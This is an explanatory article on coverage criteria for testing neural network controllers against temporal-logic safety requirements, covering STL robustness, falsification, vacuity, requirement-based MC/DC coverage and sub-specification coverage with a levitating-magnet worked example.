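# Coverage Criteria for Testing Neural Network Controllers Against Temporal-Logic Safety Specifications

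## Neural controllers, temporal-logic requirements and what coverage measures

A neural controller is a trained neural network that repeatedly reads the state of a physical system and outputs a control command, such as a car's acceleration or the flow rate of cooling water. Engineers mostly test such controllers in simulation. They run a scenario, record the signals and check them against a safety requirement written in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time. One run that violates the requirement shows that the design has a fault, but a thousand runs that satisfy it show much less, because they may all exercise the same undemanding part of the system's behaviour. A coverage criterion specifies what a set of tests should exercise, so that testers can count how much of it the tests have reached. Ordinary software has well-established criteria, such as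 the share of program statements that the tests execute. It is much less obvious what to count for a neural network in a feedback loop with a physical system, and researchers have proposed several candidates, including parts of the requirement, neurons, regions of the input space and kinds of output.

### The closed loop

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) divides a cyber-physical system into a plant and a controller. The plant is the physical part, whose next state depends on its current state and the controller's command. The controller computes that command from the plant's state and an external input, such as the acceleration of the car ahead. This is called a closed loop because each command changes the state that the controller uses to compute the next one.

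Conventional controllers are designed by hand. A PID controller responds to the current error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. Model predictive control uses a model of the plant to predict the results of possible commands over a short period, then picks the command with the best predicted outcome. Song and colleagues trained neural replacements for the conventional controllers in nine open-source systems, including a cruise control, a chemical reactor and a rocket lander. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which commands are rewarded.

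In closed-loop testing, the tester picks only the test input, meaning the initial condition and the external signal for one simulation. The simulator then produces a trace, the record over time of all input and output signals. Everything the network reads after the first instant depends partly on its own earlier commands, so the tester can't simply present it with a chosen state halfway through a run, as one can show a chosen picture to an image classifier. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes two further difficulties. Safety requirements usually concern the system and its surroundings together (a collision with a pedestrian involves both), so testers have to validate the combination. A failure scenario is also a whole trajectory, which makes the space of scenarios combinatorially large. In practice,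 testers reduce that space by giving the external signal a simple shape, such as a constant value over each of a few segments, so that the test input becomes a short list of numbers.

### A levitating magnet

The NN benchmark shows all of this on a small scale. It belongs to a yearly competition between testing tools, whose latest results appear in Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*. The system holds a magnet in the air at a requested height. Its only input is the requested position, Ref, which lies between 1 and 3, and its only output is the actual position, Pos. A simulation covers 40 seconds in steps of 0.01 seconds. In the stricter of the competition's two input formats, Ref consists of exactly three constant segments, so a test input is three numbers between 1 and 3, which form a point in a cube.

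The model derives from a demonstration that MathWorks' *Design NARMA-L2 Neural Controller in Simulink* documents. An electromagnet sits below the magnet, the magnet can move only vertically, and the command is the current in the coil. The designer first trains a neural network to predict the plant's behaviour, in a form that amounts to

$$\text{future position} \approx f(\text{recent history}) + g(\text{recent history}) \cdot u,$$

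where *u* is the next current and the network supplies *f* and *g*. Because *u* stands outside the nonlinear functions, the controller can solve for it: subtract *f* from the desired position and divide by *g*. Nobody trains the controller separately. It follows directly from the learned model, and any error in the model turns into a wrong current. Song and colleagues' networks, by contrast, learned to map states to commands. Both kinds count as neural controllers, but the difference is worth remembering when a coverage measure looks inside the network.

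### Requirements in signal temporal logic

The magnet should settle near the reference after every change. Signal temporal logic (STL) turns a wish of that sort into something a program can check. The smallest formulas are predicates, inequalities on signal values of the form *h*(*x*(*t*)) ≥ 0; the speed limit "speed ≤ 120" becomes 120 − speed ≥ 0. Larger formulas grow from predicates by the grammar

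$$\varphi ::= \mu \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \mid \varphi_1\, U_{[a,b]}\, \varphi_2$$

where μ is a predicate, ¬ is "not", ∧ is "and", and *U* is "until" with a time window from *a* to *b*. "Or", "implies", "always" and "eventually" are abbreviations that one can build from these.

A trace either satisfies an STL formula or violates it, but STL also defines a number, the robustness ρ, that measures by how much. Robustness is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it, and its magnitude is the margin. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the standard rules, which are listed below. In continuous time, suprema and infima replace the maxima and minima.

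| Formula | True at time *t* if | Robustness at time *t* |
|---|---|---|
| *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 | the inequality holds at *t* | *h*(*x*(*t*)) |
| not φ | φ is false at *t* | −ρ(φ, *t*) |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | both hold at *t* | the smaller of the two values |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | at least one holds at *t* | the larger of the two values |
| always[*a*,*b*] φ | φ holds at every moment from *t*+*a* to *t*+*b* | minimum of ρ(φ) over that window |
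| eventually[*a*,*b*] φ | φ holds at some moment in that window | maximum of ρ(φ) over that window |
| φ₁ until[*a*,*b*] φ₂ | φ₂ holds at some *t*′ in that window, and φ₁ holds from *t* up to *t*′ | maximum over *t*′ of the smaller of ρ(φ₂, *t*′) and the minimum of ρ(φ₁) from *t* to *t*′ |

An implication "if φ₁ then φ₂" means "not φ₁, or φ₂", so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂).

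For the magnet, let the error be |Pos − Ref| and the tolerance 0.005 + 0.03·|Ref|. The tolerance is 0.035 at Ref = 1, 0.065 at Ref = 2 and 0.095 at Ref = 3. The competition's requirement is then

$$\text{always}_{[1,37]}\big(\text{error} > \text{tolerance} \rightarrow \text{eventually}_{[0,2]}\ \text{always}_{[0,1]}\ \text{error} < \text{tolerance}\big).$$

If the magnet is out of tolerance at any moment from second 1 to second 37, a full second within tolerance must begin within the next two seconds. The formula depends on at most the first 37 + 2 + 1 = 40 seconds of behavior, which is exactly the length of a simulation.

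A violation occurs when the magnet is out of tolerance at some moment and the following three seconds contain no unbroken second inside the band. How far out it is hardly matters. A magnet that is a whole unit away just after the reference jumps still meets the requirement if it settles in time, whereas one that wobbles narrowly across the edge of the band every 0.8 seconds can violate it while being inside for most of the run. The time bounds matter for testing too. Corso and colleagues recall the old distinction between safety properties (something bad never happens), which a single concrete counterexample can refute, and liveness properties (something good happens eventually), whose violation takes a formal argument. "The magnet settles eventually", with no deadline, is a liveness property, since no finite simulation could refute it, but a single trace can refute the same requirement with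 a deadline of a few seconds.

### Robustness by hand

Suppose the reference stays at 2, which makes the tolerance 0.065, and the trace consists of five invented samples, one second apart. Because the trace is so short, the outer "always" runs over times 0 and 1 here instead of 1 to 37.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pos | 2.300 | 2.100 | 2.040 | 2.010 | 1.980 |
| Error | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
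| Tolerance − error | −0.235 | −0.035 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.045 |

The calculation goes from the inside out. With samples a second apart, "always[0,1] error < tolerance" covers two neighbouring samples, and its robustness is the smaller of their two margins. At times 0, 1, 2 and 3, the robustness is −0.235, −0.035, 0.025 and 0.045. "Eventually[0,2]" then takes the largest of three consecutive values, which is 0.025 at time 0 and 0.045 at time 1. The trigger "error > tolerance" has robustness 0.235 at time 0 and 0.035 at time 1. The implication takes the larger of the negated trigger value and the "eventually" value, so its robustness is also 0.025 at time 0 and 0.045 at time 1. The outer "always" takes the smaller of these, so the trace has robustness 0.025 and the magnet narrowly satisfies the requirement.

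If the third sample moves from 2.040 to 2.090, its margin becomes −0.025, no calm second begins by time 2, and the robustness of the whole trace drops to −0.025, which is a violation. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use the term "critical time" for the moment that determines the robustness value, which here is 2 seconds. Most of the other samples could change considerably without affecting the result. For example, the first trace would still have a robustness of 0.025 if the magnet had started at 2.9 instead of 2.3.

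The margin can be read as a distance between traces. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove that the robustness of two traces differs by no more than the largest distance between them at any instant. Any trace that stays less than 0.025 from the first one, with the same reference, therefore also satisfies the requirement. Their proof measures a predicate by the distance to the boundary of the set where it is true, while the table above uses the raw value of *h*. The two measures are equal for the magnet under a fixed reference, but not in general. Multiplying an inequality by a thousand, for example, multiplies *h* by a thousand but leaves the distance unchanged. A robustness of 0.4 on one requirement and 4 on another is therefore little help in judging which is closer to failing.

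### Falsification, and what a failed search leaves open

Falsification is the search for a test input whose trace violates the requirement. Since the sign of the robustness separates violation from satisfaction, the search becomes a minimisation:

$$\min_{(x_0,\,u)}\ \rho\big(\varphi,\ M(x_0,u),\ 0\big),$$

where *x*₀ is the initial condition, *u* now stands for the external signal, and *M* is the simulator, which returns the trace. The basic loop that Song and colleagues describe is short. An optimiser proposes a test input, the simulator runs it, a monitor computes the robustness, and the optimiser uses the values so far to propose the next input. The loop stops at the first negative value or when the budget runs out, which in the competition means 1,500 simulations. Simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation can fill the optimiser's place, and lately so can large language models.

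An example from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues shows how a robustness value can guide an optimiser towards a counterexample when a pass-or-fail verdict cannot. The speed of a car with a conventional automatic transmission must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Full throttle at the first three of seven control points and none afterwards brings the car to 119.6 within that window, a robustness of 0.42. Full throttle throughout brings it to 120.2, a robustness of −0.21 and therefore a counterexample. The two runs look alike, and the small positive robustness of the first indicates to the optimiser that it is close to a violation.

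If a search that regularly finds faults in similar systems runs out of budget without finding one in this system, that is some evidence of correctness, but we can't measure how strong it is because of how the search works. In *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems*, Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017) make the slightly too strong claim that nothing follows about correctness.

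An optimiser searches in the direction of falling robustness, and Adimoolam and colleagues observe that it can spend much of its search near local optima that contain no violation. The 1,500 simulations may then all be variations on a handful of scenarios. The critical time makes this worse, because the optimiser receives a single number that depends on one moment of the trace and carries no information about the rest. When a requirement mixes signals of different scales, such as engine speed in thousands and road speed in tens, the larger signal can also dominate the robustness and mask the smaller one's behaviour. The tests are not independent random draws either, because each depends on earlier results, so one cannot estimate a failure rate from the number of passes.

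Falsification tools can miss violations by neural controllers. When the competition loosened the magnet's tolerance by raising the factor from 0.03 to 0.04, the tool ForeSee found no violation in five of its ten runs, although another tool, GLLMPro, found one in all ten. Someone who saw only one of those five runs would have had no evidence that the controller was faulty. Song and colleagues compared conventional and neural versions of the same systems and concluded that existing falsification methods, mostly designed for conventional controllers, are not effective enough on neural ones. If so, failing to find a violation is weaker evidence of safety for a neural controller than for a conventional one.

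### A score for a test suite

Corso and colleagues write that testers deem a system safe either when they have found no failure after adequate exploration of the possible disturbances or when the estimated probability of failure falls below an acceptable threshold. Coverage is an attempt to say what "adequate" means. In the notation of Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2020), *Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage*, a coverage criterion *C* is a set of things that a test suite *T* should exercise. Call each of them a coverage unit. If *R*(*T*, *C*) is the set of units that at least one test in *T* exercises, the score is

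$$K(C,T) = \frac{|R(T,C)|}{|C|}.$$

A coverage score ranges from 0 to 1. Adding a test can never lower it, but unlike a count of simulations, it does not increase when a test repeats what others have done.

The hard part is choosing *C*. For example, two tests for the magnet might use the references (1.2, 2.6, 1.4) and (2.8, 2.2, 1.1) on the three segments. If each segment's range is split at 2 and the units are the eight combinations of low and high, the first test covers low-high-low and the second covers high-high-low, so the score is 2/8, or 25%. *C* could instead have only two units, "the trigger is true at some moment" and "the trigger is false at some moment". If the magnet settles after each jump, either test alone covers both units, and the same suite scores 100%. Both scores are correct, but neither can be interpreted without knowing the units. The score also gives every unit equal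 weight, however dangerous the corresponding behaviour is.

An infeasible unit is one that no test input can reach on the system under test. Adimoolam and colleagues found such units among the states of industrial models, where an algorithm can waste much of its time trying to enter regions that the plant cannot reach. Partly for that reason, they chose to cover the input signals, which the tester sets directly. Infeasible units also limit the coverage score. If a fifth of the units are infeasible, the best possible suite scores 80%, and the tester usually cannot tell whether the missing fifth is unreachable or merely untested. When units come from requirements, some can be reached only by a violation, such as "the magnet leaves the band and fails to settle in time". Such a unit is infeasible for a correct controller, so a complete score would mean that the controller violates its requirement.

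Units can also be mutants, which are copies of a system or formula with one small deliberate change. A test covers a mutant by revealing a difference from the original.

### Three questions behind one number

People use a coverage score to answer at least three questions, and a test suite can do well on one and badly on the others.

One thing coverage can measure is whether the tests exercised the requirement. Bartocci and colleagues want at least one test to exercise each requirement in the specification in a meaningful way. A test in which a magnet never leaves the tolerance band does not do this, because it passes without the settling clause ever applying (a vacuous pass). Scores of this kind count parts of the formula or of an automaton built from it. Because they do not depend on the type of controller, they can be used for a network, a PID rule or a human operator, but they give no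 information about how a network arrived at its commands.

Tests can cover a requirement without exploring much of the controller's behaviour. A single jump of the reference from 1 to 2 can exercise the whole settling requirement and still leave the controller untested at every position above 2.5. Coverage of behaviour is measured in units taken from the input space, the output signals or the network itself, and the score can also guide the search. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a falsifier for neural controllers with two nested loops. The outer loop favours inputs that raise a coverage measure over time, and the inner loop lowers the robustness around promising candidates. High coverage does not show that the tests came close to a violation, because a suite can visit many of the network's internal states in runs where the magnet hovers safely.

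The question an operator or regulator would most like to settle is how likely an undetected violation is. Corso and colleagues treat that as a task of its own, apart from finding some failure and apart from finding the most likely one. They define the failure probability as

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\big],$$

the expected share of traces *f*(*x*) that violate the property ψ when a stated distribution generates the test inputs *x*. When *x* ranges over the input space, this share is the violation volume. Khandait and colleagues consider guarantees of this kind especially important when a search finds nothing, though only one tool in the 2026 competition, Part-X, supplied them. A ratio of units reached cannot stand in for such an estimate. The fourth of the magnet's eight reference combinations may hold nearly all the violations or none, and *K* is the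 same either way. The probability has a dependence of its own, on the distribution. Draw the three references uniformly from 1 to 3 and the magnet has one failure probability; draw them from the logs of a machine that seldom moves far from 2 and it has another, with the same controller and the same requirement.

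## Coverage of the parts of a temporal-logic formula

A tester can easily produce a vacuous pass with the magnet. If the reference stays at 2 and the magnet is already close to 2 when checking starts at second 1, the trigger "error > tolerance" stays false for the whole run, so the run passes even if the controller would have handled a jump in the reference badly.

The robustness value does not show when a passing run has tested nothing. Suppose five samples taken a second apart give positions of 2.020, 2.010, 2.000, 1.990 and 2.010. The error never exceeds 0.020, the tolerance is 0.065, and the calculation from the earlier worked example gives a robustness of 0.055. The trace in which the magnet started outside the band and settled had a robustness of only 0.025, so a tester who ranks runs by margin would rate the run that tested nothing as safer. To tell the two passes apart, the tester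 has to check whether each part of the formula affected the verdict.

### Vacuity

Hardware engineers ran into this problem early with model checkers, programs that explore every reachable state of a finite model and either prove a property or return a counterexample. A model checker will prove "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment" for a design that never sends a request. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes Beer and colleagues, who reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

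Beer and colleagues, and later Kupferman and Vardi, worked on detecting such passes automatically. The underlying definition, as Whalen, Rajan and colleagues (2006), in *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing*, state it, is that a model *M* satisfies a formula *f* vacuously if *f* has a subformula φ that one can replace with any formula ψ whatever without changing the result:

$$M \models f \iff M \models f[\varphi \leftarrow \psi].$$

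Trying every ψ is impossible, but Beer and colleagues showed that replacing each atomic subformula with "true" or "false" is enough. For a formula that holds, the replacement is whichever constant makes the formula harder to satisfy. In the request example, replacing the acknowledgment with "false" reduces the formula to "there is never a request". If the design also satisfies this formula, the original holds regardless of the acknowledgment.

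A tester has traces instead of a complete model, so the check has to work on traces. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), Dokhanchi and colleagues separate formulas that are vacuous in themselves from formulas that become vacuous on a particular system. They consider request-response requirements such as

$$\text{always}_{[0,5]}\big(\text{req} \rightarrow \text{eventually}_{[0,10]}\ \text{ack}\big),$$

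and they name antecedent failure, where the condition before the arrow never becomes true, as one of the main sources of vacuity. They detect it by mutating the formula. A mutant with "false" in place of the response does the job, because it holds on exactly those traces that contain no request in the first five seconds. They also advise against rewriting such requirements so that "not" appears only in front of single predicates. The rewriting turns the arrow into "no request, or eventually an acknowledgment", which no longer shows which part was the trigger.

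### Property coverage

A vacuous trace does no harm in a large test suite if other traces exercise the parts of the requirement that it misses. Tan, Sokolsky and Lee turned vacuity detection into a coverage criterion in *Specification-Based Testing with Linear Temporal Logic* (2004) by asking whether at least one trace in the suite exercises each part. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is an older logic related to STL in which time advances in discrete steps, propositions are true or false, and operators have no time bounds. Its symbols are G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until".

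The coverage units come from the formula's syntax tree. The tester mutates a subformula and looks for a test that satisfies the original requirement but violates the mutant. Such a test shows that the subformula affected the result.

To apply this to the magnet, let *p* stand for "error > tolerance" and *S* for "a calm second begins within the next two seconds", where a calm second is an unbroken second inside the band. The requirement becomes

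$$\text{always}_{[1,37]}\,(\neg p \vee S).$$

Replacing *S* with "false" gives the mutant "the magnet never leaves the band". A passing trace violates this mutant only if the magnet leaves the band, so a vacuous pass does not count toward coverage. Replacing ¬*p* with "false" gives the mutant "a calm second always begins within two seconds, whether or not the magnet is out of tolerance". A trace that satisfies the requirement and violates this mutant is unusual but useful.

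Whalen and colleagues doubted that Tan and colleagues' method was practical. A model checker often returns a lasso-shaped test, which is a finite run-up followed by a loop that repeats forever. To obtain a finite test, Tan and colleagues repeat the loop as many times as the system has states. That number is very large for many real systems, and it is infinite for a magnet whose position and speed vary continuously.

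### The avionics rule, carried over to temporal formulas

Whalen and colleagues pointed out that requirement-based tests can cover all the existing code without revealing that the programmers forgot a function. They therefore measured coverage on the requirements instead, adapting to them the strictest coverage rule in common use for code.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is mandatory for the most critical categories of avionics software. A decision is a Boolean expression in a program, such as the test in an if-statement, and a condition is a part of it that contains no logical operators. A test suite achieves MC/DC if it

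- uses every entry and exit point,
- gives every condition in every decision all its possible outcomes, and
- shows that each condition affects the outcome of its decision independently.

For the decision "a or b", three tests are enough to show that each condition can affect the outcome: only *a* true, only *b* true, and neither true. The first and third tests differ only in *a*, so the change in outcome is due to *a*. A test with both true wouldn't help, because changing either condition alone would leave the decision true.

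A temporal formula differs from a decision in two ways. Its truth depends on a whole trace, and testers of a correct system expect to see only the true outcome. Whalen and colleagues therefore ask for traces that satisfy the formula because of one particular condition. They write *A*⁺ for the set of obligations that together show every condition in *A* contributing to its truth, and build the set from the inside out. The rules that matter here are

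$$\begin{aligned}
(A \wedge B)^+ &= \{a \wedge B \mid a \in A^+\} \cup \{A \wedge b \mid b \in B^+\}\\
(A \vee B)^+ &= \{a \wedge \neg B \mid a \in A^+\} \cup \{\neg A \wedge b \mid b \in B^+\}\\
G(A)^+ &= \{A\ U\ (a \wedge G(A)) \mid a \in A^+\}\\
F(A)^+ &= \{\neg A\ U\ a \mid a \in A^+\}
\end{aligned}$$

The rule for "or" requires the other side to be false, since it would otherwise hide the contribution of the condition being tested. The rule for "always" requires *A* to hold at every step, and the condition being tested to be responsible for it at some step. The rule for "eventually" gives credit only at the first step when *A* becomes true, which is why the criterion is called unique first cause coverage. For the formula F(*a* ∨ *b*), a trace in which *a* first becomes true at step 2 and *b* at step 5 covers *a* but not *b*.

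They also define two weaker criteria. Requirement coverage needs any one passing test for each requirement. Antecedent coverage applies to requirements of the form G(*A* → *B*) and needs a passing test in which *A* is true at least once.

### Obligations for the magnet

Whalen and colleagues wrote their rules for LTL, but the rules can also be applied to the magnet example if each operator keeps its time window. Let *q* be "error < tolerance" and let *C* be "always[0,1] *q*", which means that the error stays below tolerance for the next second. Then *S* is "eventually[0,2] *C*".

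1. The rule for "or" applies to ¬*p* ∨ *S*. To credit the trigger, *S* must be false, which gives ¬*p* ∧ ¬*S*. To credit the response, ¬*p* must be false, which gives *p* ∧ *s* for each *s* in *S*⁺.
2. The rule for "eventually" gives *S*⁺ in terms of *C*⁺. Since *q* is the only condition inside *C*, the rule for "always" simply returns *C*, and *s* becomes "no calm second until a calm second", which is *S* again.
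3. The outer "always" adds that the whole requirement holds before, at and after the chosen moment.

Unique first cause coverage produces two obligations for this formula, one for each condition. The table lists them with the weaker criteria, and φ stands for the complete requirement.

| Criterion | Obligation | What the trace must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement coverage | φ | any pass, vacuous or not |
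| Antecedent coverage | φ and eventually[1,37] *p* | the magnet leaves the band and settles in time |
| Unique first cause, response *q* | φ and eventually[1,37] (*p* ∧ *S*) | the same, because φ guarantees *S* whenever *p* is true |
| Unique first cause, trigger *p* | φ and eventually[1,37] (¬*p* ∧ ¬*S*) | a moment inside the band with no calm second beginning in the next two seconds |

The obligation for the trigger is the special trace from the mutation example, in which the magnet recovers slowly but within the time allowed. At some moment *t*, the magnet is inside the band, but it must leave within a second, because otherwise a calm second would begin at *t*. Once it leaves, the requirement allows two seconds for a calm second to begin. That calm second must begin later than *t* + 2, so the recovery takes more than one second and at most two, counted from when the magnet left the band.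 (This ignores an error exactly equal to the tolerance.)

This test is useful because it brings the magnet closer to its deadline than a quick recovery would. Good engineering can also make a unit infeasible. If a controller always settles within a second, no test input covers the trigger, and its score stays at 50%.

### Did the condition really matter?

Pecheur, Raimondi and Brat (2009), in *A Formal Analysis of Requirements-Based Testing*, argue that unique first cause coverage is too lenient. Their example is again F(*a* ∨ *b*), on a trace where neither *a* nor *b* is true at first, then *a* becomes true, then *b*. The criterion counts *a* as covered. But if *a* is made false everywhere and the rest of the trace stays the same, the formula still holds because *b* becomes true later, so *a* does not have the independent effect that MC/DC requires.

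They propose a stricter definition. A trace is an adequate test for a condition if it satisfies the formula and changing only that condition's values can make it violate the formula. They also give rules for deriving a formula that describes exactly these traces, and prove the rules correct for formulas in which the condition occurs once. For *a* in the example, the derived formula is F(*a*) ∧ G(¬*b*), which means that *a* must happen at some point and *b* must never happen.

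The two definitions give the same obligations for the magnet's requirement because settling is the only acceptable response. They would differ if the requirement were "settle or sound an alarm within two seconds". A trace in which the magnet settles and the alarm sounds half a second later would count as covering settling under unique first cause coverage, but not under the stricter definition.

The stricter definition is difficult to apply to conditions that depend on each other. Pecheur and colleagues give the example of *x* ≤ 0 and *x* > 0, where changing one always changes the other, and they see no general solution. Such pairs are common in requirements on physical signals. The magnet's trigger and response compare the same error with the same tolerance, so no simulation could change one at a given instant without changing the other. A trace can still satisfy both obligations because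 the response comes later than the trigger, but the variant that proves independence cannot be simulated.

### A test on a flight guidance system

Whalen and colleagues tried the three criteria on the mode logic of a flight guidance system, the part that determines which modes of operation are active. They had 293 requirements in LTL and a formal model close to production quality. To generate a test, they gave the model checker NuSMV the claim that no run satisfies a given obligation. If the claim is false, NuSMV returns a run that satisfies the obligation, and that run becomes the test. They then measured how much of the model each test suite exercised.

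| | Requirement coverage | Antecedent coverage | Unique first cause coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations | 293 | 293 | 887 |
| Tests found | 293 | 293 | 715 |
| Generation time | 3 min | 14 min | 35 min |
| States of the model covered | 37.19% | 98.78% | 99.12% |
| Transitions covered | 31.97% | 89.53% | 99.42% |
| Decisions covered | 46.42% | 85.75% | 83.02% |
| MC/DC of the model | 0.32% | 23.87% | 53.53% |

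Most of the improvement in state coverage comes from requiring the trigger to occur. Without this condition, NuSMV typically returned a run that went from the initial state to one where the trigger was false, which satisfies the requirement trivially. Unique first cause coverage more than doubled the MC/DC score again. Decision coverage fell slightly because NuSMV can assign any value to variables that a requirement doesn't mention, and the values it assigned in the antecedent suite happened to cover more decisions.

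NuSMV proved that no test could satisfy 172 of the 887 obligations, about 19%. In each case the condition was not needed for the requirement to hold. Whalen and colleagues could explain many of these by implementation choices that satisfied stronger claims than the requirements made. They still called the number startling and found several previously unknown weaknesses in the requirements, so trying to cover a formula can help debug it.

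The experiment measured how much of the model the tests exercised, not how many faults they found. Staats, Whalen and colleagues later measured fault finding, using 25 sets of 200 mutants of the system and 25 reduced test suites for each criterion. Suites for the more rigorous criteria were also better at finding faults, which makes the ranking more believable, but all of this evidence concerns conventional software with discrete logic.

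### From LTL to signals

Four things change when the formula is in STL and the trace comes from a simulator.

**Time bounds.** An STL response has a deadline, whereas an LTL response may come at any later step. A recovery that takes 0.1 seconds covers the unit for the magnet's response just as well as one that takes 1.9 seconds. To cover behaviour near the deadline, a tester has to add a unit for it. The obligation for the trigger does require a slow recovery, but only because of how the time windows in this formula overlap.

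**Finite traces.** A test of (*a* ∨ *b*) U *c* may end before *c* has come true. Strictly, such a test doesn't satisfy the formula, so it can't cover anything. Whalen and colleagues argue that it may still have shown how *a* and *b* affect the formula's value, so they offer a weakened version that accepts any trace that could be extended to satisfy the formula. This choice doesn't arise in the magnet example because the simulation runs as long as the requirement needs. It would arise if runs were cut to 20 seconds to save time.

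STL has no "next step" operator, so the gear-change requirements that Khandait and colleagues list for a car with a conventional transmission controller use "eventually between 0.001 and 0.1 seconds later" instead. With samples 0.01 seconds apart, that covers the next ten samples, so the trigger "not in first gear now, in first gear next" can be true at ten successive samples for a single gear change. If the magnet leaves the band for five milliseconds between two samples, the trace doesn't include it, so neither the verdict nor the coverage score can reflect it.

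Coverage does not distinguish near-misses from other misses, because a unit is either reached or not. With a tolerance of 0.065, a trace whose largest error is 0.064 gets as little credit for the trigger as one whose largest error is 0.001, while a trace with an error of 0.066 at a single sample gets full credit if the magnet then settles. The trigger's robustness does distinguish these three traces, with values of −0.001, −0.064 and +0.001 respectively.

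Testers can also look for covering tests without a model checker. Each obligation is itself an STL formula, so a falsification tool can search for a trace that satisfies it by minimising the robustness of the obligation's negation. However, a failed search doesn't prove that an obligation is impossible to cover, as NuSMV did for 172 obligations. If a falsifier fails to cover the magnet's trigger, the controller may always recover quickly, or the search may have been poor. Testers will usually lack such a proof when a neural network runs in a loop with a nonlinear plant.

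### Covering the ways to fail

One can also turn the criterion round and count the distinct ways in which a system could violate its requirement. The recipe is to negate the formula, split the result into alternatives and look for a test for each. The negation of the magnet's requirement is

$$\text{eventually}_{[1,37]}\big(p \wedge \text{always}_{[0,2]}\ \text{eventually}_{[0,1]}\ \text{error} \geq \text{tolerance}\big).$$

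The magnet can be out of tolerance above or below the reference, so *p* is an "or". "Eventually" distributes over "or", so the negation splits into violations that begin above the band and violations that begin below it. The tester can also split the window from 1 to 37 into one part for each of the three reference segments, which makes six alternatives. "Always" does not distribute over "or", because a magnet that fails to settle may swing across the band instead of staying above or below it. A tester who wants a separate unit for the swinging has to write one by hand.

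A conjunction of requirements has an obvious split into parts, because violating any one part violates the whole. Ordinary falsification does badly on conjunctions. The robustness of a conjunction is the smallest of its parts' robustness values, so the optimiser tends to reduce the robustness of whichever part is easiest to violate and report the same fault repeatedly.

*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies neural controllers and defines sub-specification coverage as the fraction of a formula's parts that at least one discovered trace violates. In one example, a network steers a car that must keep its heading within 90 degrees of the road's direction and stay within 2 metres of the centre line. This gives four sub-specifications, an upper and a lower bound for each quantity. In 50 trials, the established falsification tool PSY-TaLiRo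 found violations of both heading bounds but neither distance bound, which is 50% coverage.

Their own tool, Synthify, works as follows.

1. It fits a cheap linear program to imitate the neural controller. For the car, the steering command is roughly 0.207 times the heading angle minus 0.313 times the distance, minus 0.272.
2. It picks one sub-specification to attack. With probability 0.9 the choice is random; otherwise it takes the one with the lowest robustness so far.
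3. It searches for a violation by simulated annealing, with the linear program in place of the network.
4. It reruns any violation with the real network. If the violation disappears, Synthify uses the failed case to refine the linear program.

Shi and colleagues tested Synthify on eight systems, including a cart-pole, a quadcopter, a lane keeper, and platoons of four and eight cars. The controllers were all trained with reinforcement learning and had between 440 and 1,200 neurons. The specifications had between 1 and 30 parts. Each tool had 50 trials per system, and the whole experiment ran ten times. Synthify found a violation in every trial, while PSY-TaLiRo found one in 54.5% of trials. Average sub-specification coverage was 83.9% for Synthify and 35.3% for PSY-TaLiRo.

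Success rate and coverage need separate columns because a tool can have a high success rate and low coverage. On the pendulum, Synthify succeeded in 100% of its trials but covered only 25% of the specification, so every trial found a violation of the same part out of four. On the cart, PSY-TaLiRo succeeded in 99.8% of trials and covered half of the specification. When Shi and colleagues switched off the selection of sub-specifications, Synthify's success rate stayed at 100% but its coverage dropped to 46.0%.

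The benefit of spreading the effort across sub-specifications looks solid, but it is less clear how sophisticated the selection method needs to be. In a separate comparison of settings, choosing sub-specifications purely at random gave 83.3% coverage, always choosing the one with the lowest robustness gave 59.8%, and the mixture with 0.9 gave the best result, 93.3%. Shi and colleagues picked 0.9 on the same eight systems they used for the evaluation, so the mixture's advantage over random choice may be partly luck.

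Sub-specification coverage is hard to use as a stopping rule. A perfectly safe controller scores zero by definition. Shi and colleagues took their systems from a published set of fifteen and left out seven whose controllers had never violated a specification; those seven would presumably have scored at or near zero. The pendulum's coverage was 25% at every setting they tried, and its three uncovered parts could be impossible to violate or just difficult. The score measures how varied a collection of failures is, so it helps an engineer who is about to repair a controller much more than one who has found no failures.

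LawBreaker (2022), a framework by Sun and colleagues for testing self-driving software, applies the same idea to traffic laws. It searches for different ways to break a law rather than many instances of one way. This approach suits traffic laws because they can often be broken in several ways. For example, a rule might forbid a car from crossing the stop line when the light is red, or when it is yellow and the car could have stopped. These are separate violations, and repeatedly finding the first gives little evidence about the second. However, LawBreaker tests a complete driving system with many modules, so its results don't isolate the behaviour of a neural controller.

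### Equivalent formulas, unequal scores

All these measures count parts of a formula as written, so a suite's score can depend on how the requirement is expressed. Whalen and colleagues count each occurrence of a condition separately, so (*A* ∧ *B*) ∨ *A* has three conditions, even though it is logically equivalent to *A*. Under their rules, the obligations for the first *A* and for *B* both require *A* to be true and false at once, so no suite can score above one third. If the same requirement is written as *A*, a single test achieves 100% coverage.

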